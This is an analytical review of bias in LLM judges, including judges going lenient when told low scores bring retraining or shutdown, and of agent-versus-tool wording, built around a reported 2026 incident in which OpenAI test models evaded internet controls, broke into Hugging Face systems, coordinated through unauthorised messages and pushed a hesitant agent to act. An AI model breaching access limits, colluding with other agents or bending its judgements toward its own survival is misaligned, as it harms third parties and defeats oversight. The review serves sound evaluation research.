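Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether a file's name changes the mark a language model gives the text. The texts were four unpublished pieces by Popov, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales. Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, marked the writing quality from 0 to 10. The file was called either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge marked each text 152 times under each filename, always in a new conversation, for a total of 10,944 marks.

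Popov compared the marks given to texts under the three language-model names with the average of those given under "Sergey" and the plain filename. The model names lowered the marks from Sol and Argon but raised those from Sonnet. In a second study, the same three judges marked 90 texts written by language models, and Popov compared the model names only with human names. All three judges gave lower marks under the model names.

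The change of comparison group explains much of Sonnet's apparent reversal of preference. Popov's other results from the first study imply that Sonnet scored the file with no name about 0.25 points lower than the one labelled "Sergey". The middle column below uses those results to compare model names with human names in the first study too.

| Judge | First study: model names against "Sergey" and no name | First study: model names against human names | Second study: model names against human names |
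|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.13 |

Sonnet did not clearly give higher marks to texts with model names than to texts with human names. It gave lower marks to texts with no name, so an unlabelled text is not necessarily a neutral baseline.

Labelling a text with a model's name lowers its mark by only about 1% or 2% of the scale on average, but the effect on particular texts can be larger. Compared with the plain filename, a rival company's model name raised Sonnet's mark for the chess overview by 0.77 points and lowered its mark for a teaching assignment by 0.11. In the second study, about 18% of the label-related variation in Sonnet's marks was consistent from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two judges.

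How the judge receives the label may also matter. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so Popov typed each name into the prompt. In a small check with one text, typing in the Claude label raised Sonnet's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened an actual file in a different setup, the label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

### Labels for a judge's own work

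Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because a model that writes well deserves high marks from every judge, including itself. A judge may also recognise its own style. In Popov's second study, Sol and Argon scored unlabelled texts from their own company's models 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Sonnet scored its own company's texts 0.28 points lower.

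Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten models each picked 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

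Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (4.88 against 3.79), but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, judges gave their own selections an average bonus of 0.18 points. The bonus fell to 0.003 points when they also excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar marks.

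Self-preference therefore disappears partly because those two judges were left out. In another analysis, Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed the bonus to differ between them. The estimate was still 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. This shows no reliable bias shared by all the judges, though some may still favour their own work and others may mark it down.

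Labels had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection again, this time labelled either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which was true. The selection's actual source made almost no difference (0.02 points).

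All ten judges rated text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as others' work. Compared with its ratings of unlabelled text, Claude Opus 4.7 rated text labelled as its own higher and text labelled as others' work the same. GPT-5.5 rated text labelled as others' work lower than unlabelled text. Six judges both raised their ratings for text labelled as their own and lowered them for text labelled as others' work.

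A repeat with research proposals found a smaller effect of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised novelty ratings but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12 points, so it did not simply make the judges more generous. An overall score could hide these opposite effects.

Speaker tags can imply authorship without stating it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often judge an action as safer or more correct when it appears in one of their own turns than when a user presents it. The bias was usually strongest when the model really had produced the action. Simply stating who wrote a piece of code typically moved a model's average score by less than half a point out of ten. This is fairly close to Chae and colleagues' result of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, which is about 7% of the scale's range.

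### A sentence about the system's fate

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether each of 1,520 responses was safe or unsafe, and varied the judges' system prompt. Some versions said that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down. Another said that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

The judges became more lenient on average in every version. In the most extreme case, a judge called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the plain prompt, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety datasets, but averaging their detailed results over both datasets gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

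A search of one judge's written reasoning found no words about retraining, shutdown or deployment. If that search was thorough enough, reading a judge's explanation would not reveal that the extra sentence had affected its verdict.

The plain prompt contained one short sentence, while the others added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Adding any passage about a safety evaluation might have caused some of the leniency. To rule this out, the experiment would need a version with a passage of similar length that doesn't mention the system's future.

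### How severely models and people judge errors

A judge's score can be wrong even if it does not change with a label. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 25 Chinese university students with four language models. The students and models rated descriptions of photographs from 0 to 100, with lower ratings for more severe errors. Each description had one error, in the person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. Raters compared the description with either the photograph or a correct description.

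Sun and colleagues' estimates imply these average ratings when raters saw only text.

| Wrong detail | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 26 | 70 | 44 |
| Colour of clothing | 38 | 79 | 62 |
| Age | 51 | 78 | 66 |
| Type of clothing | 59 | 87 | 70 |

The students treated a wrong colour as much worse than a wrong age, but GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models did not. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, put the errors in the same order as the students but separated some of them less clearly. Sun and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the other models have learned social norms about gender but don't process colour in the special way human brains do.

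GPT-4o was also far more lenient than the students overall. Correlation, a common measure of agreement, doesn't detect this difference because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the students' was 0.72. When GPT-4o saw the photographs, it became much stricter, and its ratings for gender errors fell to 37, compared with the students' 25.

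These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may differ. The human standard also varies, since people in a similar experiment in 2020, unlike the students, considered colour errors the worst. But models can still be too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave flawed code 4 out of 5 when a human expert gave it 2. It attributes such leniency to tidy code hiding problems that appear only when the program runs.

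### Why an author's name differs from "agent" or "tool"

An author's name can be evidence about quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-2:" in front of answers, which suggested that an outdated model had written them. This lowered one judge's scores by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, while "GPT-4:" had almost no effect. An evaluation should not depend on such clues when the answer itself is available, but a judge that is unsure about an answer has some reason to use them.

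Labels may also affect models more than people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged the style of literary passages written by humans and by AI. When the experimenters swapped the authorship labels, people chose the AI passages 13.7 percentage points more often, and the models chose them 34.3 points more often. Wording that has a small effect on people in experiments may therefore still have a large effect on LLM judges.

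*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closer to the question of agents and tools because its labels name a kind of system. The judges compared two summaries from the same language model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. With an ordinary prompt, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured, depending on the judge. However, the labels still describe two different technologies, and a judge could expect one to produce better summaries.

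Calling a system an agent or a tool involves no such claim, so it may affect scores less. But it can also change what the judge is marking, which an author's name does not. For example, "Did the agent handle the record carefully?" is about the system's conduct, while "Is the summary accurate?" is about its output.

The two words also have technical meanings in this field. In the *From Text to Voice* prompt, the "AI agent" is the system under evaluation and a "tool" is something it can choose to use. Replacing "agent" with "tool" throughout the prompt would make it nonsense, so an experimenter would need another word, such as "software", to present the system as a tool.

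### A label-swap test on one transcript

Such a test could use the hospital summary that lists 50 milligrams instead of 5. The judge sees the patient's record and the summary, and rates the worst error from 0 (harmless) to 10 (life-threatening). The record and summary stay the same in every version of the test, and only the introduction changes.

| Version | Introduction |
|---|---|
| Agent | The hospital's assistant read a patient's record and wrote this summary for the nurse. |
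| Tool | The hospital's software was used to generate this summary of a patient's record for the nurse. |

The tool version follows one of Hou and colleagues' editing rules, which changes "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". Both versions mention the hospital and the nurse, so the people involved are equally visible in each. The question refers to "the worst error in the summary" in both versions, because "the assistant's worst mistake" would describe the system as an agent even in the tool version.

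The judge scores both versions many times, in a new conversation each time. The scores come in pairs that share the same settings and the same order of instructions. *MCP-Bench* shuffles the order of its criteria and averages five sets of scores, and the same shuffles could serve here. For each pair, the experimenter calculates:

d = score with the agent version − score with the tool version

The average of these differences estimates the effect of the wording. If s is their standard deviation and n is the number of pairs, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

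average d ± 2 × s ÷ √n

Suppose the ratings from 64 pairs average 7.9 with the agent version and 7.6 with the tool version, and s is 0.8. The average difference is 0.3, and the margin is 2 × 0.8 ÷ 8, or 0.2. The agent version therefore raises this judge's severity rating for this summary by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size D, the experimenter needs about (2.8 × s ÷ D)² pairs. With the same s, a difference of 0.3 requires 56 pairs, and a difference of 0.1 requires about 500. The penalty Popov found for model names was roughly 0.1.

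A third introduction would show whether the effect comes from the agent description or from any change of words. It could reword the tool version as "This summary for the nurse is output from the hospital's software, based on a patient's record." If scores for the two tool versions also differ by 0.3 points, the original result is little evidence that the agent description matters.

Repeating the test on one summary cannot show what would happen with another. Popov's results suggest that the effect of a label can vary widely between texts, so the test needs many transcripts. If the true effect varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of t, and the experimenter scores m transcripts with n pairs each, the standard error of the overall average is:

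√(t² ÷ m + s² ÷ (m × n))

If t is 0.3 and s is 0.8, taking 640 pairs from one transcript gives a standard error of about 0.30, so a study could easily miss a real average effect of 0.3. Spreading the same 640 pairs across 64 transcripts, with ten from each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

Error detection needs a different calculation because the judge either flags the wrong dose or does not. McNemar's test, which Gupta and colleagues used for their safe and unsafe verdicts, counts only the cases where the verdict changes between versions. Suppose a judge reads 200 summaries with planted errors, once in the tool version and once in the agent version. It flags 14 errors only in the tool version and 4 only in the agent version, and gives the same verdict on the other 182. If the wording had no effect, the 18 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven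 would happen about 3% of the time.

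## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the dispute over how to describe it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and no human directed it.

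Experts then described this failure in both agent and tool language. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside a separate analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in what he called plain English. In these accounts, "agent" is also a technical term for one running copy of a model with its own task. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" and compares two agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Patel wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found one another's messages, and that a few hours of failure probably felt to them like a week.

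Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses his argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", but wrote that they do not experience time, feel excitement, want anything or die. He thought Patel's language would distract from OpenAI's lax testing, make it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

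Patel answered in an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He said he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that the behaviour makes no sense without concepts such as intention and motivation.

*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) shows that people at the same company disagree about which language to use. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. Her colleague Henry Shevlin warns that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as "inert, passive, and dumb". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the technology a tool, while an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon recommends picturing "guys living in computers". Sriram Krishnan, a technologist, praised Patel's timeline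 but raised two objections, the first to the anthropomorphic language.

### One finding in two vocabularies

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI concluded that the difficulty of the tasks and the agents' persistence with them helped cause the incident.

An agent description of this finding might read: "The agents refused to give up on tasks they could not solve. They decided to look for answers on other companies' systems, although some recognised that this was probably unauthorised."

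A description of the system as a tool might read: "OpenAI tested a model on tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The model's training had reinforced similar shortcuts. On those tasks, the software generated commands that accessed other companies' systems."

| | Agent version | Tool version |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Adds that some agents' reasoning mentioned the limits of the task; leaves out the training | Adds the training; leaves out the reasoning that came before the actions |
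| Foreseeability | Makes the access sound like a surprising choice | Makes it sound like a predictable result of the training and the test |
| People responsible | Mentions nobody at OpenAI | Mentions OpenAI, but could suggest that staff wanted the access |

Both versions leave out the best evidence on foreseeability. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent posting messages and using the internet without permission, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. In the path model of blame, these facts bear on whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm, and a writer can include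 them whether they call the system an agent or a tool.

Published accounts are more mixed than the two short versions. Patel calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and says OpenAI got lazy when it wrote the program that scored the test. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by the artist Eryk Salvaggio, retells the incident as a series of decisions by OpenAI. But Salvaggio still writes that the model "finds an exploit", which describes it as an agent. He also says OpenAI turned off all the model's safety mechanisms, whereas OpenAI says it reduced them, so an account that focuses on people can be exaggerated too.

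A writer can also leave people out of a sentence without describing the AI system as an agent. OpenAI says that the wider implications of the messages "were not yet understood" without saying who had not understood them, although it goes on to mention the team and the leaders.

### Predicting what agents will do

Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that people predict AI systems better when they treat them as human-like. During the incident, some agents planned while others carried out the plans. Agents helped with tasks that brought them no benefit, persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, and sometimes refused to cooperate. According to Goedecke, someone who sees agents as broadly human-like would expect all this, while someone who sees them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each behaviour.

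He bases this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and aims because that helps explain what it does. Saying that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king is more useful than saying that it is multiplying numbers. Neither statement implies that Stockfish is conscious.

One of OpenAI's findings supports him. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. But some had read a published description of the test stating that they also had to reach the answer by the intended method. They shared this with the others, and many kept working for days. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have expected them to stop. To predict what they did, an observer needed to know what the agents had read and what they were treating as true,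 which is ordinarily called a belief.

Still, Goedecke drew up his list after the incident, when everyone knew what had happened. He also says that people on his side arguably predicted cooperative, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, but picking out a successful forecast afterwards reveals little about how many others failed. A fairer comparison would be to have people forecast the results of a new test before anyone ran it, with some using each way of thinking.

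The rival theory Goedecke argues against is also weaker than it needs to be. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and that training had reinforced some kinds of cheating. This explains much of the behaviour without comparing agents to people, and engineers can use it to decide what to change. Goedecke says that anyone who expects software trained on human writing to act like humans already agrees with him. If so, the two sides may often make the same predictions.

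Comparing AI systems with people can also mislead. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung distinguishes a weak form of anthropomorphism, which treats a system as human-like in order to predict it, from a strong form, which assumes it is like a human in every respect. The strong form could have made the incident seem impossible, since a person would be unlikely to go to such lengths for a test.

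The word "civilization" also suggests a population of different individuals. Salvaggio points out that 1,200 agents are one model run 1,200 times, so they may all make the same mistake. An auditor who pictured 1,200 colleagues might wrongly expect some of them to catch it. However, the copies did not all behave alike: OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

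### Builders and their responsibility

Many critics care more about who gets the blame than about prediction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls talk of autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape responsibility while its models look extremely powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel makes a similar point about the phrase "going rogue". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, says OpenAI encouraged the humanlike framing. OpenAI did write that agents "set their sights on" its networks and respected another agent's "tactical command".

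Goedecke replies that blaming OpenAI doesn't depend on the vocabulary. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that interns lack minds before holding the company responsible. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also agrees that OpenAI must answer for the incident, but defends the humanlike language because it helps non-specialists understand what happened.

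Goedecke is right about the logic, but the critics are worried about what readers notice. That worry is reasonable, though the evidence for it is weak. A reader who spends twenty minutes on Philip and Alexander may remember little about the team that saw warning signs in May. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, some mock jurors who could no longer blame an AI system did not shift its share of the fault to the company behind it. But in most of the experiments with separate ratings, agent wording did not reduce the blame on companies, and Hou and colleagues found that anthropomorphic articles hardly changed whom the public held responsible.

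### Advice on rewording

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people build a system to do and presenting people as the ones who act. They object to words that imply thought or feeling, including less obvious ones such as "struggles" and "coax". Some of their replacements are easy to adopt, such as "model errors" for "model mistakes". They replace "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they chose partly for its unpleasant acronym, so a reviewer who wanted neutral wording could not use it.

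Other replacements would make an account of this incident less accurate. Bender and Inie change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which names the people who made the choice. The same edit here would produce "OpenAI used its models to hack Hugging Face", and readers would think that staff had ordered the hack. In Carro and Lagnado's bank stories, blame for the user depended heavily on whether the user had ordered the action.

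They also replace "goal" with "success condition". But the agents kept going after they found the answer, which had already met the test's real success condition. A writer therefore needs some way to describe what the agents were pursuing, even if only "the agents acted as if the test also checked their method".

The Associated Press gives journalists similar advice. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* quotes its warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The news agency tells reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. An incident report should cover these points however it describes the system. The column's author, Anika Collier Navaroli, likens the agents to a child who worked out a hotel's internet password and had "a ton of motivation". This makes the incident less mysterious, but it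 fits poorly with the warning because a child really does want things.

A writer could describe the finding about unsolved tasks by combining the facts from both versions: "OpenAI ran the model with reduced safeguards on tasks that none of its models had solved. Nobody asked it to access other companies' systems. Some agents wrote that doing so might be unauthorised, and agents then did it. An OpenAI team had seen related behaviour in May." This is longer, but a reader can check each sentence against a record.

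### Lessons from ape-language research

Psychologists had a similar argument about chimpanzees in the 1970s, when several teams tried to teach apes human language. Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, then studied videotapes and concluded that he was often copying his teachers.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare the ape studies with research on AI "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They say the ape studies attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They want research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

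They wrote a year before the incident, but their criticism of anecdotes applies to how people retold it. Patel quotes a few vivid messages out of more than 70,000. He also says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the exchange. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part, so "the agents wanted" describes a small minority. OpenAI's investigation did not rely only on anecdotes. It also measured how often agents communicated without permission and found that this rose during one of the model's training runs.

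People can also over-interpret a language model more easily than a chimpanzee. Terrace's team had to decide whether a movement was a sign, whereas the agents wrote in English. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that this made their messages look eerily like people talking.

The comparison with Nim has a limit. If he was only copying, the main claim that he had learned a language was false, but the agents had broken into another company's systems even if they were only reproducing patterns from human text.

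### When "the agent decided" can be checked

Seth's list of objectionable phrases mixes claims about feelings, which investigators cannot confirm from a log, with claims about behaviour, which they often can.

| Patel's wording | What investigators can check | What the logs cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The agents "naturally assumed" that the test would catch cheating | Whether they wrote about such a check and acted as if it existed | Whether they consciously believed anything |
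| They were "giddy with excitement" | Whether their messages used excited language and their behaviour then changed | Whether they felt anything |
| Agents "died trying" | When each run ended, and what the agent did just before | Whether there was a life to lose |
| They formed a "civilization" | How many exchanged messages and how they divided the work | Whether the comparison with human societies is a good one |

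"The agent decided to access the system" can be checked if it means that nobody had told the agent to do so, that it could have done something else, and that different information would have changed what it did. Logs are usually enough to check the first two claims, but checking the third requires an experiment.

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Investigators could recreate that moment in a sealed simulation and run it 200 times, half with the second agent's message and half without. If the agent went ahead in 60 of the 100 runs with the message and 10 of the 100 without it, the message clearly influenced its choice. If it went ahead in 60 of each, the explanation that "the other agent persuaded it" would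 be wrong, however persuasive the exchange looked. This test does not assume that the agent's written reasoning shows what caused its action.

If "decided" means only that the software did something, a reviewer can delete it because it adds nothing to "did". The simulation cannot confirm the stronger meaning, that the agent consciously weighed its options.

### Disagreement about words and about the incident

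Experts disagree about how to word the incident, but their dispute does not show that wording changed anyone's verdict. Patel, Seth, Goedecke and Salvaggio use different terms, yet all criticise OpenAI's precautions or hold the company responsible.

They and other commentators disagree more about what kind of problem the incident was. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, mocked the word "civilizations" and saw mostly basic computer security mistakes. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people who see only engineering failures to townspeople who blame a fire on badly chained dragons and then breed bigger ones.

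In this dispute, the choice of words matches the judgement, but the judgement may have come first. Someone who thinks the incident was a basic security failure has good reason to reject "civilization", just as people who think an outcome was intentional tend to choose verbs such as "broke". Patel also stressed the agents' messages, while Salvaggio stressed the missing safeguards, so even if their readers had reached different verdicts, nobody could attribute the difference to wording alone.

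## What evaluation protocols can do

Commentators on the Hugging Face incident each chose which facts to present and how to word them. An evaluation team can make both choices before grading starts, and it can delay or withhold information from graders. Withholding information that could sway evaluators, such as who or what produced an output, is called blinding.

### Two current practices

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects in fields such as animation and architecture to measure how much freelance work AI systems could do. Evaluators compared an AI agent's work on each project with the version a professional had delivered, and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. They knew which version was the AI's, and their training covered common AI failures, such as nonsensical text in images.

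There are good reasons to tell evaluators which version is the AI's and which is the professional's. The professional's version shows what a finished job looks like, and an evaluator who knows where AI systems tend to fail will find more of the failures. But an evaluator who searches the AI's files for garbled text may not search the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to forgive the AI for minor flaws that the professional's version shared, which helps only if the evaluator notices the flaw in both.

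The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence against bias, because evaluators who share a bias would also agree. Agreement is also likely to be high when evaluators reject almost every project. The best agent of 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every case in which evaluators had rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. To check for wrongful rejections, they sampled 50 projects and found none. This means, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5.8% of rejections were wrong. The sample was too small to rule out a bias larger than the result itself, because if 5.8% of rejections had been wrong, the best agent's true success rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

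The study of circuit explanations, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, hid more. Two people rated what four versions of an AI system had written about 17 parts of neural networks, without knowing which language model each version used. Their agreement was high even by Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

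Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.83 for the descriptions of the parts and 0.96 for the descriptions of the whole task.

Hiding the source from evaluators is easier when every system writes short texts in the same format. In the freelance projects, the AI's work often had obvious errors, so evaluators would probably have recognised it even if the source had been hidden. Blinding becomes more useful as AI work improves, because evaluators' expectations are more likely to affect close judgments.

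However, hiding a model's name does not hide how the instructions describe the system. A team worried that calling it an agent or a tool will affect judgements has to hide or standardise the description as well.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) comes closer to this. Its evaluators were told only that they were comparing "two conversational clinical AI systems for psychiatric encounters". The researchers gave the transcripts random codes and removed formatting markers, turn counts and length information. They also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, since such people might expect a particular result.

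### Guidance on blinding

Official guidance offers little to teams that rely on human graders. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators. The guidance covers evaluations graded by software, often with an LLM judge, and leaves out red-teaming, expert assessment and most issues specific to testing agents.

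The network advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for every model, and to compare an LLM judge's scores with human scores on a sample. It does not tell them to blind the people who provide those human scores. If a description sways these people, an LLM judge that shares their bias will look accurate. A draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similarly narrow scope. NIST says it addresses automated benchmark evaluations.

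NIST has also run tests with people, and its instructions show how hard it is to keep to one description. In a pilot reported by NIST (2025), red-teamers had to make the guardrails of an "AI application" fail. "Application" suggests a tool, but the instructions also told red-teamers to get it to "divulge" the plot of a television series or "hold back" harmless information, words that usually describe a person keeping a secret. The materials include no second version of the instructions, so nobody can tell whether this mixture affected the results.

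Researchers outside government have written more specific advice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. When people grade a model's answers, the report must at least describe the graders' instructions and state whether the grading was blind. The rule requires only disclosure, so a report that discloses unblinded grading still meets it.

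*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers remove metadata, shuffle the outputs and use graders who have no other part in the study. It also recommends that they report what participants, administrators, graders and analysts each knew. The guidelines are for trials of how AI affects people's performance, but this advice applies equally well to grading an AI system's output.

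Readers also need to check what "blind" means in an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes testing on "blind data", meaning data the model has not seen. Google DeepMind (2026) uses "double-blind" for a method that keeps test questions secret from the model's owner. Both methods protect against a model that has practised on the test, but neither limits what graders know about the system.

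### A protocol in two stages

A team can hide whether a system is described as an agent or a tool while graders judge its output, then reveal the description when they judge responsibility. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a similar order, which it calls "staged unblinding". Three annotators wrote their own marking criteria and graded an AI system's answer before they saw the automated criteria or grade.

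1. The team writes the instructions, the severity scale and the list of parties before it sees any results. The instructions refer to "the output" throughout.
2. Someone who will not grade replaces file names, headings and speaker tags with random codes, and shuffles the outputs. The text of each output stays the same.
3. At least two graders work separately and mark every passage they think is wrong. The outputs include some errors that the team has planted.
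4. The team combines the confirmed errors into one list. Graders rate how bad each would be if nobody caught it.
5. The team locks these answers and reveals a fixed list of facts about the system's role.
6. Graders record what caused each error.
7. Graders rate how responsible each listed party is, on a separate scale for each.
8. A grader who now thinks an error is more or less severe adds a second rating, and the team keeps both.

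The planted errors let the team calculate recall and F1, as in the experiment with managers. Without the shared list in step 4, a careless grader who found only the worst error would give a higher average severity than a careful grader who also found ten small errors.

Evaluation protocols should ask about cause and responsibility separately because people use "blame" for both, as the computer science students did in 1995. A grader should be able to record both that a software fault caused the wrong dose and that the hospital is responsible for not testing the software.

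When two graders disagree, *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for companies, has a third settle the answer. It uses a measure for decisions only if agreement between graders (kappa) is at least 0.6. Below that, the company revises the marking criteria. The team should publish the original answers as well as the settled ones so that readers can see any gap between them. In NIST's pilot, annotators found a guardrail violation in 29% of the definite answers that NIST lists as uncalibrated and in 18% of those it lists as calibrated. The two sets differ in size, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

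*EnterpriseVal* also has a way to save graders' time. An LLM judge scores every output, people score a random sample, and the sample corrects the judge:

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs − average of (judge's score − human score) on the sample

Suppose an automated judge gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 7.2, and it scores 0.6 points higher than people on the 100 outputs that people also scored. Subtracting the difference gives a corrected average of 6.6. On average, this method gives the score that people would have given, however poor the judge is. If the word "agent" or "tool" has swayed the people, the corrected score contains their bias too, so the wording still needs to be hidden from them.

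### Facts in place of "agent" and "tool"

To judge responsibility, graders need to know what the system did, including whether it chose its own methods, as it did in some of the bank-hacking stories. The words "agent" and "tool" convey this poorly because readers have to guess what they imply. Four questions can replace these labels.

| Question | Hospital summary | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
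| Who set the goal? | The hospital, which requested a summary for the nurse | OpenAI, which set the test tasks |
| Who chose the means? | No person; the log contains a dose recalculated from the patient's weight | No person; the agents' commands reached other companies' systems |
| What access did people grant? | Reading patient records | A test environment without open internet access |
| What did people authorise? | Copying doses, not recalculating them | Work on the test tasks, not entry to Hugging Face's systems |

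The details of the hospital's log and permissions are invented for this example. In a real report, each answer should point to a record, such as an instruction, a permission setting or a log entry. If no record exists, the answer should be "unknown", which is more useful than a confident description of what the system did, because a missing log may itself be a failure.

The question about means is the hardest to answer neutrally. "The system chose to recalculate the dose" describes the system as an agent again, while "Nobody's instructions mentioned recalculating doses" gives graders the same evidence and lets them decide whether to call the recalculation a choice.

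These four facts are not enough to judge the people involved. They leave out, for example, the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in May. Auditors therefore need a second list, covering what each party knew, had tested and had a duty to check.

### Who can receive blame

The question about responsibility should list every party graders may choose and define responsibility. If the list omits the AI system, graders can shift fault to the victim or the user, as some mock jurors did. Requiring percentages to total 100 can cause similar shifts.

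Separate scales for each party let the team include the AI system without forcing graders to take blame away from the company. If a law or contract excludes the system, the team should say so on the form and offer an answer such as "part of the fault belongs to none of these parties", so that a grader who mainly blames the software can record that view.

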